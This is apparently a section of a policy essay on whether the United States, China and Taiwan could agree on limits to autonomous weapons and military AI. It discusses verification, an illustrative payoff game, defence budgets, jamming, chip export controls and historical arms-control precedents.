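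A promise of human control is easiest to define when it covers only nuclear use, because it then concerns a single decision and only a few governments. Lamberth and Scharre conclude from past agreements that success is more likely when the rules are simple and the parties are few. But they think a rival probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. Such a promise would also leave out the software that informs the decision. It is still fairly credible, since a government that let a machine decide would risk its own survival.

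Rules on visible behaviour offer the best chance of verification in the region's disputed waters. Lamberth and Scharre suggest agreeing on how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels. If governments promised to keep armed crewless boats at least 500 metres from any crewed ship, a captain could check compliance by radar, without seeing any software. Compliance would not prove that a person controlled the boat, but the distance would reduce the danger if nobody did. The rule would also give each side a reason to comply. In Lamberth and Scharre's account, states keep such agreements mainly because they fear that rivals will answer a violation in kind, which rivals can do only if they can see it.

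But an accident can end a rule that depends on retaliation. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler then ordered the Blitz. A faulty boat that came within 500 metres of a rival's warship could set off a similar exchange. Radar would show that the boat had broken the rule, and a tamper-evident log could help its owner show that nobody had ordered it to.

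## Whether restraint would cost too much military advantage

A promise of human control is hard to check, and sceptics conclude that no government in a serious military competition will keep one once breaking it brings an advantage. They argue that each side gains by fielding AI whatever the other does. When Hegseth released the Pentagon's AI memoranda in January 2026, he said America's adversaries were "running a wartime arms race", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*.

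### Why each side might field AI first

To illustrate the logic, consider a simple game in which the United States and China each choose between restraint, which means having a person approve every attack, and fielding AI quickly, which means letting weapons choose targets wherever that gives an advantage. The numbers are invented, and higher is better. The first in each pair is the value to the United States, and the second is the value to China.

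| | China restrains itself | China fields quickly |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **United States fields quickly** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 6 by fielding military AI quickly and 4 by holding back too. If China fields quickly, the United States gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by holding back. Fielding quickly is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice. Both therefore field quickly and get 2, although each would get 4 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise that nobody can check doesn't help, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

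But the table leaves out accidental war. Suppose that each side would lose 100 points in such a war, and that its probability is zero if both hold back, 3% if one fields quickly and 4% if both do. Each side's average loss is then 3 points when one fields quickly and 4 when both do. Subtracting these losses from the scores in the table gives a different game.

| | China restrains itself | China fields quickly |
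|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains itself** | 4, 4 | −3, 3 |
| **United States fields quickly** | 3, −3 | −2, −2 |

If China holds back, the United States now does better by holding back too, but if China fields its weapons quickly, the United States should still do the same. With these numbers, each side should hold back if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do so. A promise backed by some evidence could therefore be enough for both to hold back, even if neither can inspect every weapon.

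The result depends on how bad the war would be. If the war meant a loss of less than about 67 points, the sceptics would be right again, because the two points gained by breaking the promise would outweigh a 3% risk of war. If the loss were more than 200 points, each side should hold back regardless of what the other did.

Nobody knows the real values of the numbers in the game, and governments may disagree about them. A Chinese leader who thinks that only American weapons are likely to malfunction will see little reason to slow China's own. An American commander may fear losing a deliberate war over Taiwan more than starting one by accident. The game also treats military AI as a single choice, but a navy could refuse to let software launch nuclear weapons and still use it to track submarines.

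### What the armed forces are buying

American spending plans fit the sceptics' argument. The Pentagon's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) describes one investment as a way "to win the AI arms race". The Pentagon asked for $58.5 billion for AI and the networks that connect its forces, including $46 billion for computing centres. It also requested $53.6 billion for its Drone Dominance programme, of which $39.2 billion was for autonomous systems and the factories to make them and $14.4 billion was for defences against drones. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), the budget of one small office for autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

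Congress has been less keen on the plan to pay for this. All of the Drone Dominance money depended on a reconciliation bill, a special budget measure that the Senate can pass by a simple majority. *‘A terrible risk’* (Novelly, 2026) reports that senators who oversee defence spending doubted in June that another such bill would pass. Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion this way in October, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026).

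In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* listed $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems. This may not be directly comparable with the request, whose regular budget also included about $15 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, but it suggests that the increase will be far smaller than the Pentagon wanted. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that in that case the Pentagon might give up some expensive weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*).

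Money may not be enough, either. In August 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. The exact number fielded is secret, but it appears to have been only hundreds by the deadline, according to a newspaper review cited by the trade site DroneXL (2026).

China publishes a total defence budget but no comparable figures for drones or military AI. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, its forces displayed uncrewed aircraft designed to fly alongside fighters, large uncrewed submarines and armed ground robots. A parade can't show how many of these are in service or how autonomously they operate. China's main advantage may be industrial, because its companies make most of the world's small civilian drones and many of their parts. In a long war, China could probably replace its losses faster than the United States.

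Taiwan has published the most detailed plans. In June 2026 its Cabinet proposed buying 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 uncrewed boats over six years, according to Focus Taiwan (2026), the English service of the Central News Agency. The opposition, which controls the legislature, rejected the plan's special budget of NT$210 billion (US$6.6 billion). In August it passed its own law, which provides NT$40 billion a year for six years (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56 billion spending cap*, 2026).

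The Cabinet tried again a week later with a request that includes more than 40,000 attack drones, 600 reconnaissance drones and 100 small attack boats for 2027, according to Focus Taiwan's *Cabinet proposes US$19.12 billion supplementary budget* (2026). The parties agree that Taiwan needs drones but disagree about how to pay for them.

These plans show that governments are competing, but not that they have rejected human control. American budget documents and Taiwan's law both group autonomous systems with remotely operated ones, and a government could buy 40,000 drones and still have a person choose every target. Safety and speed do not always conflict either. Part of the American money for AI would pay for testing, and a drone that attacks the wrong ship is ineffective as well as dangerous.

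### Why a weaker defender may need autonomy

Jamming makes it harder to have a person choose every target. The pilot of a small attack drone watches video from its camera and sends commands by radio. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the picture freezes and the drone stops responding. Both armies in Ukraine jam so heavily that they also fly drones controlled through long fibre-optic cables, which limit the drones' range and can snag or break.

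In an invasion of Taiwan, Chinese ships and aircraft could jam radio signals along the coast. If jamming would stop 80 of every 100 piloted drones that Taiwan sent against landing craft, software that took over for the last kilometre could get many of those 80 to their targets. A pilot would still have chosen each landing craft, so the drones would not be autonomous weapons in the usual sense.

Taiwan would need drones that choose their own targets if jamming began before its pilots could see the fleet, or if it had more drones than pilots. A shortage of pilots is plausible for a force that wants 40,000 attack drones in a year. A stronger power can respond to jamming with missiles, submarines and bombers, but a weaker one may have little besides drones. Taiwanese lawmakers evidently expect jamming, since the August law requires at least three sites where manufacturers can test anti-jamming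 systems, among other things.

A rule that every drone must keep a working link to its operator would therefore favour the side with the better jammers. China's 2022 proposal would have this effect, because it accepts only autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time. Limits on place, time and target would be fairer to Taiwan. For example, a rule could let its forces release autonomous drones only after an invasion had begun, and only against landing craft within 20 kilometres of the coast.

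Such limits would not remove the danger. Many merchant ships and fishing boats use the Taiwan Strait, and some of their crews might not get away in time. China could also use autonomous drones to hunt Taiwan's launchers, and it could build more drones than Taiwan. Autonomy would help Taiwan resist jamming, but it would not necessarily improve Taiwan's position if both sides had it.

### What governments learned from Ukraine and Iran

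Governments in the region cite recent wars as a reason to hurry. When Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, he said the lesson of the war in Ukraine was "not that one type of drone wins wars" but that forces need a system built to adapt (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He wanted soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs to improve weapons together during a war.

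Taiwan's politicians agree that drones change quickly but disagree about how to fund them. Defence Minister Wellington Koo argues that manufacturers need steady orders over several years to build production lines and improve each batch, according to Taiwan Security Monitor, a research project at George Mason University. The opposition prefers annual budgets because a drone ordered today may be out of date by the time it arrives.

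General Anil Chauhan, the chief of India's armed forces, said in July 2025 that nobody could fight today's wars with yesterday's weapons, and urged the country to make its own drones. China's white paper that November was less specific, citing only global military trends.

The war with Iran showed how much more it can cost to shoot down a drone than to launch one. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, more than a hundred times as much as a simple attack drone, which costs perhaps $35,000. The Pentagon says cheap systems can reverse this imbalance. By November it had delivered more than 25,000 drones and counter-drone systems to its Middle East forces in 2026, for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). More than 24,000 were defences against drones, about 1,300 were attack drones, and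 a little over 100 were uncrewed boats and underwater craft.

The Senate Appropriations Committee concluded in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that American operations in 2026 had exposed shallow stocks of munitions and a "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields". Japan's defence ministry, by contrast, concluded from the Iran war that its forces must keep up with American ones.

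Most of these lessons concern numbers, price and speed of adaptation. Mishra and colleagues also write that AI and autonomous weapons in Ukraine have shown that quantity can matter as much as precision. But many of the drones in both wars had a human pilot or flew to coordinates that a person had entered. The wars are therefore clearer evidence for the value of cheap drones and of software that helps people find targets than for the value of letting a machine decide whom to attack.

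The fighting also produced evidence for restraint, though officials mention this evidence less often. The clearest example is the chatbot's mistake that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship.

### How chips and copied models affect the talks

Economic competition makes agreement harder. In October 2022 the United States banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, including those that foreign factories make with American equipment. The United States wants to stay ahead in military and civilian AI, and China objects to the controls.

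American officials have tried to keep their technology policies out of talks on AI safety. Before the Geneva meeting in May 2024 they told reporters that these policies were not open to negotiation, but the Chinese complained about them anyway. Washington's approach seems unchanged under Trump. On 19 November 2026, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, a new rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

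Washington has a good reason to keep chip controls separate from talks on an incident channel. If it offered chips in return for the channel, China could threaten to stop answering whenever it wanted more. Both countries benefit from avoiding an accidental war, so neither should need concessions to use the channel. But Beijing can link the two subjects on its own by refusing to meet. The dialogue also began inside trade negotiations, where chip controls are hard to avoid.

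Two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington in September, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although leading American companies restrict its use by competitors. Chinese officials had defended it in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

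The accusations did not stop the summit or its agreement on AI talks, but they could limit what specialists discuss. Bessent wants the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models, but an American company that suspects copying will be reluctant to explain how its model works or fails. Talks about what a drone does when it loses its radio link would be less affected, because they need not involve advanced models.

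Copying also weakens one argument for racing, because the United States gains less by rushing a model into service if Chinese companies can reproduce much of its ability within months. American officials can reply that this is a reason to stop the copying. One unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one factor among several.

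Chip controls may have less effect on drones than on the largest models. Lamberth and Scharre note that the computing power needed to train software to a given standard on a well-known image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021. At that rate, a task that took 1,000 chips would take 250 chips 18 months later. Recognising a ship from a drone's camera is a similar task. The dispute over chip controls, which disturbs the talks most, is therefore partly about a different technology from the drones that might cause a clash at sea.

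The controls may also encourage both sides to put off accepting limits, as long as each expects its position to improve. If the United States expects the controls to widen its lead, it can hope for better terms later. China may expect to catch up, partly because the controls push its companies to do without American technology.

### When rivals have limited weapons before

Rivals have nevertheless agreed on limits while competing. Lamberth and Scharre recount that leading military powers met more than fifteen times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss controls on new weapons, with modest results. They also cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states and found that governments kept the laws of war mainly when their enemies did and that "unilateral restraint is rare".

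Some rules failed because they made a weapon useless. Before the First World War, maritime law required a submarine to surface, warn a merchant ship and take its crew aboard before sinking it. Germany tried at first to comply, but a surfaced submarine was vulnerable even to a lightly armed merchant ship. A rule that a jammed drone must wait for permission could fail in the same way, because the drone could not receive it. The ban on blinding lasers, by contrast, has held, partly because armies had little need for them.

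In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, which were expensive and easy to count. The treaty slowed the battleship race for more than a decade, but the navies shifted their competition to cruisers. Japan had accepted a limit of three tons of battleships for every five tons allowed to the United States. It came to resent the ratio and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty. India and China could object just as strongly to a military AI rule that preserved an American lead.

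The Cold War offers a more hopeful precedent. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences and froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, but kept adding warheads to each missile. The table compares their situation with that of the United States and China today.

| Condition | Washington and Moscow by 1972 | Washington and Beijing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few governments have to agree | Present: two had most of the weapons | Partly present: the two lead, but many others build or buy drones |
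| Each can see whether the other complies | Present: satellites could count launchers | Mostly missing: software is hidden, though behaviour at sea is visible |
| Both fear an accidental war | Present: they had come close in Cuba in 1962 | Partly present: both warn of it, but they have not shared a comparable crisis |
| Neither expects to pull far ahead | Largely present: Moscow had caught up in missile numbers | Missing: both still hope to gain an advantage |
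| The limits cost little in war | Partly present: missile defences were costly and easy to overwhelm | Depends on the use: little for nuclear launch decisions, much for jammed drones |
| Officials negotiate regularly | Present: the arms talks had lasted more than two years | Mostly missing: one known round of the current dialogue |

The sceptics are right about broad limits on drones, because governments badly want drones and cannot easily check whether others are obeying the limits. Their argument is much weaker against narrow rules that would take away little military advantage in a war. Washington and Beijing, for example, would lose almost none by keeping software from ordering a nuclear strike, or by keeping armed robot boats away from each other's warships in peacetime.

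Fear of accidental war is the hardest condition to create through negotiation. Washington and Moscow opened their direct link and signed their first nuclear test ban within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship could have given Washington and Beijing a similar warning with far less danger, but the public learned of it months later from unnamed sources.
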